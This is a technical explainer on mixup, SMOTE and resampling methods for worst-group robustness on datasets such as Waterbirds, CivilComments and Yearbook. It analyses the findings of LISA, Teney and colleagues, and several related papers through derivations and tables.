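The majority's average weight stays at p because each image in the pair has a probability p of coming from the majority, whatever the value of λ. By this measure, mixing neither helps nor harms the minority. *UMIX* (2022) suggests a related reason why standard and in-group mixup do little for the worst group: neither gives minority groups more influence on the training objective.

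Same-label mixing may favour the majority group because it reduces the share of pure minority examples from q to q², so more examples contain some majority background. But it also reduces the share of pure majority examples and nearly doubles the share that contain some minority background.

How well the background predicts the label depends on the ratio of pure majority to pure minority examples, rather than the number of pure minority examples alone. Cross-group mixing with two backgrounds leaves no pure examples of either kind, so the background stops predicting the label. Among the original waterbirds, "only water" outnumbers "only land" by 19 to 1. Among unrestricted mixtures that show a single background, the ratio is p²/q², or 361 to 1.

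### Why a linear classifier does not change

For a linear classifier fitted by least squares to unlimited data, this change in the ratio makes no difference to the features it relies on. Let m₁ and m₀ be the average inputs for the two labels. Let S be the covariance matrix of the inputs within a label, averaged over both labels in proportion to their size. The slope of the classifier is then proportional to

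S⁻¹(m₁ − m₀).

Mixing two independent examples of the same label leaves the label's average input where it was, since λm + (1 − λ)m = m. For a given λ, it multiplies the covariance within the label by λ² + (1 − λ)². Averaging over a Beta(α, α) distribution gives

c = E[λ² + (1 − λ)²] = (α + 1)/(2α + 1),

which is 0.6 for α = 2. The slope for the mixtures is therefore proportional to

(cS)⁻¹(m₁ − m₀) = (1/c) S⁻¹(m₁ − m₀).

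The constant changes the length of the slope but not its direction, so the classifier gives the background the same importance relative to the bird. The result for LISA's Gaussian model is a special case. The general version requires only finite variances and an invertible covariance matrix, so it also covers non-normal distributions and classes of unequal size.

If the classes are equal in size, the decision boundary does not move. If they are unequal, it shifts slightly in favour of the smaller class without rotating.

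This happens because least squares uses only averages and covariances, so it cannot treat an image with no water as a special kind of evidence. Unrestricted mixing can make a classifier rely more on the background only if another factor is involved, such as a nonlinear classifier, regularisation, a limited number of images or a different way of sampling.

### What a nonlinear classifier can gain from the background

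A nonlinear classifier can respond quite differently to a background that is all water and one that is only partly water. Suppose that the two classes are the same size, each with a 95/5 split between backgrounds, and that a classifier uses only the background. On the original images, its best prediction gives a probability of 95% to the label that usually goes with the background. On the mixtures, it can give that label 99.7% when the image contains one background, and give each label 50% when the image contains both.

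The shortcut's accuracy is 95% on both the original images and the mixtures, but its log loss, the average of −ln(probability given to the correct label), falls from 0.199 on the originals to 0.083 on the mixtures. Classification networks usually train on this loss, so once the network has the shortcut, learning about the birds can reduce the loss by less on the mixtures than on the originals.

When the classes differ in size, the shortcut can also become more accurate. In Waterbirds, 77% of the mixtures with both backgrounds contain landbirds, because the dataset has more landbirds. A classifier that predicts "landbird" whenever an image contains any land is right on about 97.5% of the mixtures, compared with 95% of the original images. On unmixed images, this classifier relies only on the background, so it gets every minority-group image wrong.

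Same-label mixing can also make the bird a better cue for the same reason. It pools evidence from two examples of a class, which helps with any feature that goes with the label. If a network sometimes misidentifies birds, two waterbirds are better evidence than one. If it already identifies them perfectly, mixing can't make the bird a better cue, but it can still make the background a much better one, because the background doesn't match the label 5% of the time. In practice, the effect depends largely on how well the network can still recognise birds and backgrounds after they are blended.

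### Regularisation and small samples

The linear result can fail with regularisation, because mixing reduces the variation in the data but not the strength of the penalty. In the two-feature example used earlier for LISA's Gaussian model, the linear classifier without a penalty misclassifies 42% of minority examples, with or without unrestricted mixing.

A ridge penalty, which penalises squared model weights, adds a constant to each feature's variance in the formula for the slope. With a constant of 1, the minority error is 44.5% without mixing and 45.1% with mixing weights drawn from Beta(2, 2). The background varies more than the bird within each label (1.19 against 1) because a few examples have the unusual background. This extra variation reduces the model's reliance on the background, but the effect is weaker when mixing shrinks all the variation relative to the penalty.

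The harm in this example is tiny, and it would turn into a benefit if the bird feature varied more than the background.

A different problem arises when a class has very few examples, because a network can then easily find an irrelevant feature that they happen to share. Hackstein and Bender (2025), in *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations*, consider a feature that is unrelated to the label and present in half of all images. The probability that it takes the same value in all n images of a small class is 2^(1−n), which is 25% for three images, 0.2% for ten and practically zero for 56.

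Small groups have a similar problem to small classes. Unrestricted mixing leaves only about three pure examples of waterbirds on land per pass, though these come from a different random selection of the 56 images each time. Over 300 passes, the network would train on about 845 such examples, and on each of the 56 images many times mixed with water scenes. The changing partners might even help by making it harder for the network to memorise the exceptions individually.

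### Enlarging a small class

The mixing described so far keeps the proportions of the two classes the same. People also use mixing to enlarge a small class, which can change the proportions of the groups considerably.

The best-known method of this kind is SMOTE, the Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique, which predates mixup by fifteen years. It takes an example from the smaller class, picks one of its five nearest neighbours in the same class, and places a new example at a random point on the line between them. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 34,000 works cite it, half from outside computer science. In SMOTE, "minority" refers to a whole class, such as all waterbirds, rather than a group within a class.

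The Waterbirds dataset has 3,682 landbirds and 1,113 waterbirds, so balancing the classes takes 2,569 new waterbird images. If these come from unrestricted same-label mixing, about 2,317 will have only water in the background, 246 will have both water and land, and 6 or 7 will have only land. The table compares this with duplicating random waterbirds.

| Share of the training set | Original | Waterbirds duplicated | Mixed waterbirds added |
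|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 73.0% | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| Landbirds on water | 3.8% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Waterbirds with only water | 22.0% | 47.5% | 45.8% |
| Waterbirds with both backgrounds | 0% | 0% | 3.3% |
| Waterbirds with only land | 1.2% | 2.5% | 0.85% |

Adding mixed waterbirds more than doubles the share of waterbirds on water but lowers the share of pure waterbirds on land from about 1.2% to 0.85%, whereas duplication doubles both shares.

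Both duplication and mixing make water a better predictor of the label. Waterbirds make up 85% of the birds with only water behind them in the original data, and 95% after either method. But duplication also makes land a slightly worse predictor, raising the share of waterbirds among birds with only land behind them from 1.6% to 5.0%, while mixing raises it only to 1.8%.

Mixing images in just one class also creates a new shortcut. All 2,569 blended images are waterbirds, so a network can use the blended look to predict the label. Among the unblended images, the split between landbirds and waterbirds is still 77/23. Mixing landbirds as well would avoid this shortcut.

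SMOTE's choice of neighbours would change these numbers. If similar images tend to have similar backgrounds, its pairs will more often come from the same group. Fewer new images will then show both backgrounds, and more will show waterbirds with only land behind them, which brings the result closer to duplication.

### Measurements with SMOTE

Chakraborty, Majumder and Menzies (2021), in *Bias in Machine Learning Software*, measured how enlarging a class with SMOTE affects groups. One of their datasets, Adult, contains census records labelled by whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. About 24% of the people are in the high-income class. Men make up 86% of that class and 60% of the low-income class.

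They trained logistic regression models on the original data and on versions produced by several class-balancing methods, then compared each model's predictions for men and women. All three measures in the table are differences between the sexes, so zero is best. The last is the average of the differences in true-positive and false-positive rates.

| Training data | True-positive rate | Share predicted to have a high income | Average odds difference |
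|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Random removal from the larger class | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Random duplication in the smaller class | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| SMOTE | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.17 |

Chakraborty and colleagues attribute the damage to SMOTE worsening the imbalance between men and women while it evens out the classes, which fits the pair counts. But removal and duplication, which involve no mixing, did about as much harm on the first two measures. SMOTE was worse than both only on the average odds difference.

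The effect also depended on the classifier. SMOTE raised the difference in true-positive rates from 0.24 to 0.52 for a support vector machine, but the difference went from 0.17 to 0.16 for a random forest. So there is good evidence that balancing classes can hurt a group, but only weak evidence that interpolation is the cause.

LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) found in *The Group Robustness is in the Details* that balancing the classes by discarding images can also hurt a group. On Waterbirds, they randomly removed landbirds until the two classes were the same size. This cut the number of landbirds on water from 184 to about 56, and worst-group accuracy fell. The same procedure helped on CelebA, because the larger class (people with dark hair) contains no small group.

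The effect of enlarging a class by mixing also depends on where the first image in each pair comes from. *Towards A Holistic View of Bias in Machine Learning* (2022) describes an oversampling method that first balances the classes and then enlarges the smaller protected group within a class. The second step draws neighbours from the whole class. The paper reports that this reduced bias, and attributes the improvement to blurring the difference between the groups.

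If the first image is always a waterbird on land and the partner is any waterbird, about 95% of the new images show both backgrounds, 5% show only land, and none show only water.

### The limit on any group's share under cross-group pairing

Cross-group pairing changes how often each group appears, even when the first image comes from the whole training set. Teney and colleagues note that requiring the same class does not have this effect by itself, but can when combined with another condition.

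A group's sampling share is the fraction of all paired images that come from that group. The two images in a pair must come from different groups, so each pair contains at most one image from any given group. No group's sampling share within a label can therefore exceed one half.

With two groups, every pair contains one image from each, so the shares are exactly 50/50. The average weight of the water background for waterbirds, and of the land background for landbirds, falls from 95% to 50%. The split between landbirds and waterbirds stays at 77/23.

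With three or more groups, the groups' shares don't become equal. Suppose groups A, B and C make up 90%, 8% and 2% of a label, and each image is mixed with a random image from the other two groups.

| Group | Share of the label | Share of partners | Sampling share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 9.7% | 49.8% |
| B | 8% | 72.2% | 40.1% |
| C | 2% | 18.2% | 10.1% |

When the first image comes from A, which happens nine times out of ten, the partner comes from B four times as often as from C, because B is four times as large. Choosing the partner's group first, with equal probability, and then an image from that group would give sampling shares of 47.5% for A, 27% for B and 25.5% for C. This is one reason the details of the rule matter for a dataset like CivilComments, which has eight identities.

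The attribute can also still predict the label after mixing when it has more than two values. Suppose a second label has the shares reversed, with A at 2% and C at 90%. Before mixing, A is 45 times as common in the first label as in the second. Cross-group mixing with random partners reduces this to about five times. That greatly weakens the correlation, but mixing is guaranteed to remove it only when the attribute has two values.

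### Heavy reuse of minority images

Sampling groups equally has a drawback when one group is tiny, because its few images are reused many times. In cross-group mixing, each of the 56 images of waterbirds on land appears about 20 times per pass, or nearly 6,000 times over 300 passes. Unrestricted mixing uses every image about twice per pass.

There are 59,192 ways to pair a waterbird on land with a waterbird on water, and λ changes every time, so the mixtures vary much more than you would expect from these figures. But all their land scenes come from the same 56 photographs.

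The background alone would no longer be enough to classify these mixtures, but a network could still take a shortcut by memorising particular images. Waterbirds has 240 minority images, and every cross-group mixture contains exactly one of them. If the network could recognise a minority image even when its weight in the mixture is small, it could classify nearly all the mixtures by memorising the 240 images and their labels, without learning how to tell new waterbirds from new landbirds.

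Experiments without mixing suggest that heavy reuse of examples can be a problem. LaBonte and colleagues balanced the classes in CelebA by sampling blond people more often, so that each blond image appeared 5.7 times as often as each dark-haired one. Worst-group accuracy collapsed as training went on. The same happened on CivilComments, and also when they increased the weight of the smaller class in the loss. They believe the networks overfitted the minority group in the smaller class, which in CelebA is blond men. Well-timed early stopping seemed to reduce the problem.

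Cross-group mixing would use each image of a blond man about 17 times as often as each image of a blond woman. The comparison is imperfect because the networks in these experiments repeatedly saw the same few images without new mixing partners. Sagawa and colleagues likewise found that very large networks could do badly on minority groups when those groups received extra weight, but did well when the training data left out part of the majority.

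Yoon, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Mix from Failure*, mix pairs of classes that the network tends to confuse, which often include rare ones. They start with ordinary training and add these mixtures only in a second stage, partly because reusing the same rare examples from the beginning would speed up overfitting.

### Experiments that bear on the worry

No one seems to have published a study designed to measure whether unrestricted same-label mixing makes a network rely more on a shortcut than ordinary training does. Yao and colleagues used this kind of mixing only on datasets where label and domain are weakly associated.

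Giannone and colleagues ran the closest test, on Waterbirds. They compared their method, which pairs majority with minority images, to a version of same-label mixup that takes images from "random groups". Average accuracy was similar, but their method did far better on the worst group.

Their description of the other version is ambiguous, because they also say that it mixes any two different groups with the same label. Waterbirds has only two groups per label, so this would produce nearly the same pairs as their own method. The large gap makes more sense if both images could come from the same group, as in unrestricted mixing. Even then, the comparison shows only that unrestricted mixing is worse than cross-group mixing, not whether it is worse than no mixing.

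There is also some evidence that diluting minority examples does harm. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025) found that accuracy on minority examples fell when they mixed majority features into minority examples instead of minority features into majority examples.

Standard mixup has a comparable effect on rare classes. Yoon and colleagues tested it on a version of CIFAR-100 in which the most common class had 200 times as many training images as the rarest. The test set had 10,000 images, 100 per class. After ordinary training, the network assigned fewer than 100 of them to the 20 rarest classes. After training with mixup, it assigned fewer than 100 to the 30 rarest, although 3,000 belonged there. Yoon and colleagues explain that random pairs seldom include a rare class, and that when they do, the other class is often unrelated.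 Random pairs within a label also seldom include a rare group, but the problem of unrelated classes doesn't arise because both images have the same label.

However, Teney and colleagues found that unrestricted same-label mixing clearly improved accuracy in the worst time period of Yearbook, a set of school portraits labelled male or female, compared with ordinary training. They attribute the gain to mixing itself, since pairing examples within a label doesn't change how often each class appears. Yearbook's main difficulties are changes over time and a slight class imbalance, so the result shows that unrestricted mixing can help with a shift in the data, but it provides little evidence about a label with a 95/5 split between groups.

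## Whether the gain comes from mixing or from resampling

Cross-group same-label mixing blends pairs of images, but it also draws images from minority groups far more often than ordinary training does. These extra draws might help the worst group even without blending, as group balancing does. Teney and colleagues tried to separate the two effects and found that resampling explains some of the gains that earlier papers had credited to mixing, and seems to explain all of them on Waterbirds.

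### How a pairing rule resamples the data

Selective mixup takes the first example in each pair at random from the training set, so the first examples have the same label proportions as the data. The selection rule affects only their partners. If a label makes up a share p of the first examples and p̃ of the partners, its share of all sampled examples is (p + p̃)/2. Mixing the pairs doesn't change this share.

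If there are two labels and the partner must have a different one, then p̃ = 1 − p and each label's sampling share is exactly one half. On Waterbirds, this turns the 77/23 split between landbirds and waterbirds into 50/50, as sampling the two classes equally would.

The theorem in the paper extends this to any number of labels, C. It states that requiring a different label never makes the label distribution less even, as measured by entropy, which is highest when all labels are equally common. The proof uses

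p̃ = (1 − p)/(C − 1),

which is never further from the even share, 1/C, than p is.

This formula applies when the partner's label is picked first, with equal probability from the other labels, and then an example with that label is picked. But Teney and colleagues define the rule as a random draw from all examples with a different label, which favours common labels. The two procedures are the same when there are only two labels. With more labels, the theorem's conclusion still holds for random draws, because common labels lose some of their share to rare ones, but the effect can be much weaker. For example, if one of 172 labels has 5% of the examples and the rest are equally common, choosing the partner's label first cuts the common label's share to 2.8%, while random draws only cut it to 4.9%.

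Requiring a different attribute evens out the attributes in the same way. Requiring the same label or the same attribute changes nothing, unless the rule adds another condition.

The theorem is about pairs with different labels. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), which presents a software library for testing robustness to changes in where data come from, cites the result but applies it to the wrong rule, describing "intra-label" mixup as making the classes uniform.

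### What each rule samples on Waterbirds

The group sizes determine the sampling shares. The last column shows how often the background matches the label, with water behind waterbirds and land behind landbirds.

| Condition on the partner | Landbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Waterbirds on water | Background matches label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, with no mixing (ERM) | 73.0% | 3.8% | 1.2% | 22.0% | 95% |
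| Same label | 73.0% | 3.8% | 1.2% | 22.0% | 95% |
| Different label | 47.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 47.5% | 95% |
| Different background | 49.2% | 7.4% | 0.8% | 42.6% | 92% |
| Same label, different background | 38.4% | 38.4% | 11.6% | 11.6% | 50% |
| Same background, different label | 37.1% | 12.9% | 37.1% | 12.9% | 50% |
| Group balancing, for comparison | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 50% |

Cross-group same-label pairing balances the backgrounds within each label but not the classes. Pairing images with the same background and different labels balances the classes but leaves the backgrounds at 74% land and 26% water. In both cases, the background no longer predicts the label. The shares Teney and colleagues measured are within about two percentage points of these. Their figures show that both rules break the link between background and label, although they write that the same-background rule does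 so "unlike any other criterion". The same-background rule is unusual in also balancing the classes.

Cross-group same-label pairing draws each minority image about ten times as often as ERM does. The same-background rule draws each waterbird on land, the smallest group, about 32 times as often as ERM, but each landbird on water only 3.4 times as often. Group balancing draws them 21 and 6.5 times as often, respectively.

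LISA uses each of these two rules for about half of its batches on Waterbirds. If the first images come from the whole training set, as in its pseudocode, the minority groups together supply half of all the images, up from 5%. So LISA nearly balances the groups before it mixes any images.

### Training on the pairs without mixing them

Teney and colleagues tested the effect of resampling with a control they call selective sampling. It has three steps:

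1. Pick pairs with the same rule as in selective mixup.
2. Put both examples of each pair in the batch, unmixed, with their own labels.
3. Drop half of the examples at random, so that the batch is as large as in the other methods.

Any difference between this control and ERM must come from resampling. The difference between the control and selective mixup shows what mixing adds, although each mixed batch also uses twice as many original examples.

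According to the paper, earlier work on selective mixup lacked this control. *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024), a study of fairness between groups, draws a similar distinction, using one baseline that only balances groups and another that only mixes.

LISA's Gaussian model, with its shift Δ between the two kinds of bird, shift δ between backgrounds and covariance Σ within each group, gives an idea of what to expect. With cross-group same-label pairs and unlimited data, a least-squares classifier has a slope proportional to

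(Σ + ¼δδᵀ)⁻¹Δ without mixing, and

(Σ + (1/12)δδᵀ)⁻¹Δ with mixing weights from Beta(2, 2).

In both cases, the class averages differ only by Δ. Resampling alone removes the background shift that misleads ERM, and mixing only reduces how much the background varies within each class. In the earlier example, where one feature described the bird and another the background, both versions give the same classifier, with an error rate of 16% in every group.

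The two classifiers differ if the shifts overlap. With Δ = (2, 0), δ = (1, 2), a variance of 1 for each feature and 5% of each class in the minority group, the worst-group error is 50% for ERM, 27% for mixed pairs and 23% for unmixed pairs. Mixing the pairs can therefore slightly increase the error in this model.

### The experiments

Teney and colleagues chose five datasets on which selective mixup had already improved results. Three come from the Wild-Time benchmark, where the "domain" is a time period.

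| Dataset | Task | Measure | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Worst-group accuracy | Linear classifier on a frozen ResNet-50 |
| CivilComments | Toxic or non-toxic comment | Worst-group accuracy | Linear classifier on a frozen, very small BERT |
| Yearbook | Male or female portrait | Accuracy in the worst period | Small image network trained from scratch |
| arXiv | Category of a preprint (172 categories), from its title | Accuracy in the worst period | Standard architecture, trained on 10% of the data |
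| MIMIC-Readmission | Return to hospital within 15 days | AUROC in the worst period | Simple classifier on learned codes for diagnoses and treatments |

AUROC is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so random guessing scores 50%. The team switched to it because the network in an earlier study of the hospital data had done worse than a model that always predicts the more common class.

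The paper runs most experiments nine times with different random seeds and keeps the epoch from each run that did best on validation data. It also reruns every baseline in the same code, because published results varied a lot even for supposedly identical methods. It reports accuracies only as bar charts, so the findings below are mostly rankings.

### Waterbirds and CivilComments: little sign of a benefit from mixing

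On Waterbirds, standard mixup did worse than ERM, while group balancing did far better. With or without mixing, the same-background, different-label rule came first of the seven selective rules in the chart, and cross-group same-label pairing came second. The best rule with mixing only matched group balancing, so Teney and colleagues attribute that rule's success on this dataset entirely to resampling.

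However, the main Waterbirds experiment used a frozen network, so mixing could change how the linear classifier weighted the features but not which features the network extracted. LISA is supposed to work partly by changing what the network learns. A repeat of the test that trained the whole network gave similar results, but it covered only ERM, group balancing, and the same-background rule with and without mixing. It did not include cross-group same-label mixing, so the Waterbirds evidence for that rule comes only from frozen features.

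On CivilComments, pairing examples with the same identity but different labels, the equivalent of the same-background rule, was clearly the best kind of selective mixup, but selecting examples this way worked even better without mixing them. Sampling every combination of label and identity equally did at least as well as every other method tested. Training the whole language model gave similar results, though with only one seed.

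In Teney and colleagues' tests on CivilComments, mixing examples with the same label from different groups came last of the seven selective mixup rules. This is surprising because Yao and colleagues used only that branch of LISA on the same dataset and reported a worst-group accuracy of 72.6%, the highest of ten methods. A likely reason for the difference is that Yao and colleagues drew a batch from every group, so their examples were already balanced, while Teney and colleagues drew the first example of each pair from the whole dataset. The two teams also used different language models.

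### Yearbook: a gain that resampling cannot explain

The clearest evidence for mixing comes from Yearbook. Without mixing, the only selective rules that beat ERM required different labels, as expected for a dataset with a slight class imbalance. With mixing, requiring different labels did not help, but unrestricted same-label mixing did, even though it does not resample the data.

Combining this rule with equal sampling of the two classes gave the best result. The two techniques evidently helped in different ways, equal sampling by correcting the class imbalance and the rule by mixing within each class.

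The gain does not seem to depend on mixing examples from different periods. In the chart, same-label pairs from the same period did slightly better than unrestricted same-label pairs, and same-label pairs from different periods did worse than both. If same-label mixing worked mainly by blurring the period attribute, pairs from different periods should have done best and pairs from the same period worst. The result is better evidence that same-label mixing works as augmentation than that it reduces reliance on shortcuts.

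Resampling still mattered on Yearbook. For each rule, Teney and colleagues measured how far the sampled data were from the test data, in both label proportions and images. In most of the nine test periods, rules that brought the sampled data closer to the test data also gave higher accuracy. The relationship reversed in the first two periods, where the classes were even less balanced than in the training data.

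### arXiv and MIMIC-Readmission: both effects

On arXiv, standard mixup and all the selective rules clearly beat ERM. The selective rules also beat ERM when applied without mixing, and ranked in a similar order, so part of their gain seems to come from resampling. But if "all" includes the same-label rule, the unmixed result is puzzling, because that rule without mixing should behave just like ERM.

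Sampling all 172 categories equally hurt performance so much that its bar did not fit on the chart. The test data were only slightly more balanced than the training data, so equal sampling overcorrected. Sampling the time periods equally had a milder effect and worked much better. Another model was trained on examples resampled to match the test set's category proportions, which would be cheating in practice. Its accuracy was close to the line fitted to the other unmixed results. This supports the idea that these methods help mostly by correcting the category proportions.

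Mixing raised arXiv accuracy further, by a roughly constant amount. Selective mixup did better than the unmixed control on later periods but much worse on data from the training period.

On MIMIC-Readmission, the paper gives exact figures for how often each method sampled the more common class:

| Data or training method | Share of the more common class |
|---|---|
| Training data | 78.2% |
| Test data from later periods | 66.5% |
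| Equal sampling of classes | 50.0% |
| Different-label pairs | 50.1% |
| First example sampled equally by class, partner at random | 64.3% |

As expected, different-label pairs without mixing did as well as equal sampling of the classes, and mixing them helped a little more. The last method in the table, whose class proportions are closest to those of the test data, did best. Mixing its pairs made almost no difference.

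Teney and colleagues conclude that the effects of mixing and resampling are "additive and largely independent", and that their balance varies between datasets. They list CivilComments among the datasets where mixing is useful, but this is hard to reconcile with their finding that the best rule on that dataset worked better without mixing.

Teney and colleagues also became more cautious. In the 2023 version of their paper, they wrote that resampling explained "much of" the improvement in earlier work and was probably the main cause. In the 2024 conference version, they changed "much of" to "some of".

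### When resampling should do harm

Resampling helps only if it brings the training data closer to the data that matter at test time. Suppose a training set is split 60/40 between two labels. Pairing examples with different labels makes the split 50/50, which helps if the test data are balanced but not if they are split 80/20.

Teney and colleagues call the favourable case a "regression toward the mean", and found it in all five datasets. In the three Wild-Time datasets, the classes become more balanced in later years. In Waterbirds and CivilComments, evaluating by worst-group accuracy has the same effect, because it gives a small group as much weight as a large one. Someone who cared about average accuracy on data with the original 95/5 split would have less reason to rebalance the groups.

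To test the prediction, the team swapped the training and test periods of Yearbook. The original training data are portraits from 1930 to 1970, and the original test data are portraits from 1970 to 2010. After the swap, the test data were less balanced than the training data, and the methods that had improved accuracy before the swap reduced it.

This supports the prediction, but only on one dataset, and the swap changed more than the class balance. It also meant training on recent portraits and testing on older ones, with different hairstyles, clothes and photography, instead of the reverse. The theory may also not explain the whole result. Unrestricted same-label mixing had originally helped, and since it does not resample the data, a change in class balance alone should not make it harmful. In the 2023 version, Teney and colleagues acknowledged that they could not fully verify the failure,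 because they had chosen datasets where selective mixup was already known to work.

### What LISA's authors could reply

Yao and colleagues anticipated a related objection, that LISA might help only as data augmentation. They trained on versions of three datasets in which all groups were the same size:

| Training | Colored MNIST | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, balanced data | 73.67% | 88.07% | 86.11% |
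| Standard mixup, balanced data | 74.28% | 88.23% | 88.89% |
| LISA, balanced data | 73.18% | 87.05% | 87.22% |
| ERM, original data | 0.0% | 63.7% | 47.8% |
| LISA, original data | 73.3% | 89.2% | 89.3% |

LISA had no consistent advantage over ERM once the groups were balanced. Yao and colleagues take this as evidence that LISA works by removing spurious correlations, since it helps only when they are present. But the resampling explanation predicts the same result, because balanced data leave nothing for the pairing rule to correct. If the balanced results are worst-group accuracies, like the others in the table, balancing the data improved ERM by 24.4 percentage points on Waterbirds and 38.3 on CelebA, compared with gains of 25.5 and 41.5 from LISA.

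LISA already drew a batch from every group, so the pairing rule did not need to balance anything. This would explain why LISA might differ from the version that Teney and colleagues tested. The comparison between LISA and ERM therefore combines the effects of balancing and mixing. A balanced or reweighted baseline gives a fairer comparison, and LISA did score somewhat higher than ordinary training with extra weight on small groups.

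The invariance measurements are weaker evidence that the gain comes from mixing. They show that LISA's predictions depend less on the background than ERM's do, but Yao and colleagues did not take the same measurements on a network trained with balanced groups. Balancing could produce much of the same change, since it also stops the background from predicting the label.

LISA's gains on Camelyon17, FMoW and RxRx1 are harder to attribute to resampling. LISA used unrestricted same-label mixing on these datasets, so the same procedure without mixing would amount to ERM, and the gains probably come from mixing. But they provide little evidence that mixing weakened a shortcut, because domain and label were only weakly linked.

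Mixing might also make resampling safer. The collapse in worst-group accuracy that LaBonte and colleagues saw when they oversampled blond people in CelebA also happened with a second type of image network, the Swin Transformer. Blending each repeated image with a different partner might delay this overfitting. However, LaBonte and colleagues propose a way to reduce the repetition without mixing, by discarding part of the larger class before oversampling the smaller one.

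The experiments by Teney and colleagues were not well suited to detecting this benefit. The researchers kept the best epoch of each run, which can hide a later collapse, and they trained a linear classifier on frozen features, which has less capacity to memorise images than a whole network. A more direct test would be to train a full network on Waterbirds for the 300 epochs that LISA allows, with and without mixing, using the same pairs of images that share a label but come from different groups, and to track worst-group accuracy throughout.

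## Same-label mixing when the groups are unknown

Cross-group same-label mixing requires knowing the background of every training image. The creators of Waterbirds chose the backgrounds, so they had this information from the start. Most datasets lack it, and often nobody knows which attribute to label. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) points out that this makes it hard to reweight or resample groups, and it makes pairing images across groups hard too. When images are paired by label alone, about 90% of waterbird pairs combine two water scenes.

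Several teams have therefore guessed the groups and then mixed examples across the guessed boundary.

### Guessing groups from a model's mistakes

Most of these guesses assume that a network learns the shortcut before harder features. Waterbirds fits this assumption, since after one pass of ordinary training, the network tested by Sagawa and colleagues classified only 6.7% of its worst group correctly. An image misclassified at that stage therefore probably contradicts the shortcut. The timing matters because the same network eventually classified every training image correctly, which left no mistakes from which to guess the groups.

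Just Train Twice (2021) trains a network briefly, collects the examples it gets wrong, and trains again with many extra copies of them. Just Mix Once, by Giannone and colleagues, keeps the first stage but replaces the copying with mixing. It collects mistakes after 40 passes on Waterbirds, one on CelebA and two on MultiNLI.

Three other methods also mix guessed minority examples with majority examples of the same label:

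- Group MixUp is one step of a method by Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Avoiding Spurious Correlations via Logit Correction*. They train two networks side by side. One has a loss that emphasises easy examples, which pushes it towards the shortcut, and its current mistakes count as the minority.
- SelecMix, by Hwang and colleagues, has no explicit groups. A second network learns to place images with similar easy features close together, and the method pairs images that share a label but lie far apart.
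- InterpoLL, by Korakakis and colleagues, is for text. A very small language model, TinyBERT, learns the task first, and its mistakes count as the minority.

| Method | Examples it changes | Partner | Weight on the minority example | Label of the mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just Mix Once | All | Random example with the same label from the other guessed group | Uniform from 0 to 1 in half of the passes, skewed in the rest | Shared label |
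| Group MixUp | Guessed minority | Random guessed-majority example with the same label | Uniform from 0.5 to 1 | Shared label |
| SelecMix, same-label branch | All | Least similar example with the same label in the batch | Uniform from 0.5 to 1, if the partner is the minority example | Shared label |
| InterpoLL | Guessed majority | Random guessed-minority example with the same label | Uniform from 0 to 0.5 | Shared label |

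SelecMix always gives the partner the larger weight, because the first image usually comes from the majority, so its least similar partner is likely to be an exception. For about half of the batches, SelecMix instead mixes across labels. It pairs images with different labels but similar easy features, and gives the mix only the partner's label.

Giannone and colleagues say that the skewed weights in Just Mix Once favour the minority example. But in their formula, the minority example's weight is drawn from Beta(2, 5), which averages 0.29, so the majority example would dominate. The formula probably has the two examples swapped.

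### Four different effects on the background

The four methods sound alike, but they change the training data in very different ways. Suppose that each could be applied to Waterbirds with perfect guesses, and that SelecMix always found a partner with the other background. The average share of water in the background would be:

| Training data | Behind waterbirds | Behind landbirds |
|---|---|---|
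| Original images | 95% | 5% |
| Group MixUp | 96% | 4% |
| InterpoLL | 71% | 29% |
| Just Mix Once | 39% | 61% |
| SelecMix, same-label branch | 27.5% | 72.5% |

InterpoLL weakens the link between background and label by about half. Just Mix Once and SelecMix reverse it, so that more water suggests a landbird. Group MixUp makes the link slightly stronger because it replaces the few waterbirds on land with mixes that contain some water and leaves everything else unchanged.

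That would be a strange way to fight a shortcut on its own, but the rest of Liu and colleagues' method deals with the group sizes. During training, it adds ln P(label, attribute) to the network's score for each label, where P is the estimated share of the training set with that label and attribute. On Waterbirds, when the background is land, this raises the score for "landbird" by ln(3,498/56), or about 4.1, relative to "waterbird". The network has to overcome this difference to classify a waterbird on land correctly, so it learns more from such images. Group MixUp is meant to add variety to the minority group.

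### Strict pairing against looser pairing

Just Mix Once did far better on the worst group in Waterbirds than same-label mixing of "random groups", which probably often paired images from the same group. Giannone and colleagues also tested standard mixup, which did not improve worst-group accuracy.

These comparisons don't show that mixing was responsible. Just Mix Once takes half of its images from the guessed minority, which was 5.6% of the training set, so the baselines differ from it in sampling as well as pairing. Just Train Twice is a rough control because it duplicates a similar set of misclassified images without mixing them.

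| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 82.8% | 72.6% |
| Just Mix Once, guessed groups | 88.5% | 84.4% | 72.5% |
| Just Mix Once, true groups | 90.5% | 86.1% | 81.5% |

Copying the misclassified examples accounts for nearly all of the improvement over ERM. Mixing adds 1.8 points on Waterbirds, 1.6 on CelebA, and nothing on MultiNLI. The Waterbirds and CelebA results are the best of five runs for both methods, so differences this small are hard to trust.

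Hwang and colleagues tested SelecMix's two branches separately. Their version of Colored MNIST has ten digits, each with its own usual colour, unlike the two-class version described earlier. Corrupted CIFAR-10 gives each kind of object its own type of image damage, such as blur. BFFHQ contains faces labelled young or old, with gender as the spurious attribute. The column headings give the percentage of training images that contradict the shortcut.

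| Training | Colored MNIST, 0.5% | Colored MNIST, 5% | Corrupted CIFAR-10, 0.5% | Corrupted CIFAR-10, 5% | BFFHQ, 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 35.7% | 82.1% | 23.3% | 42.0% | 56.2% |
| Standard mixup | 36.9% | 76.3% | 23.5% | 43.4% | 52.8% |
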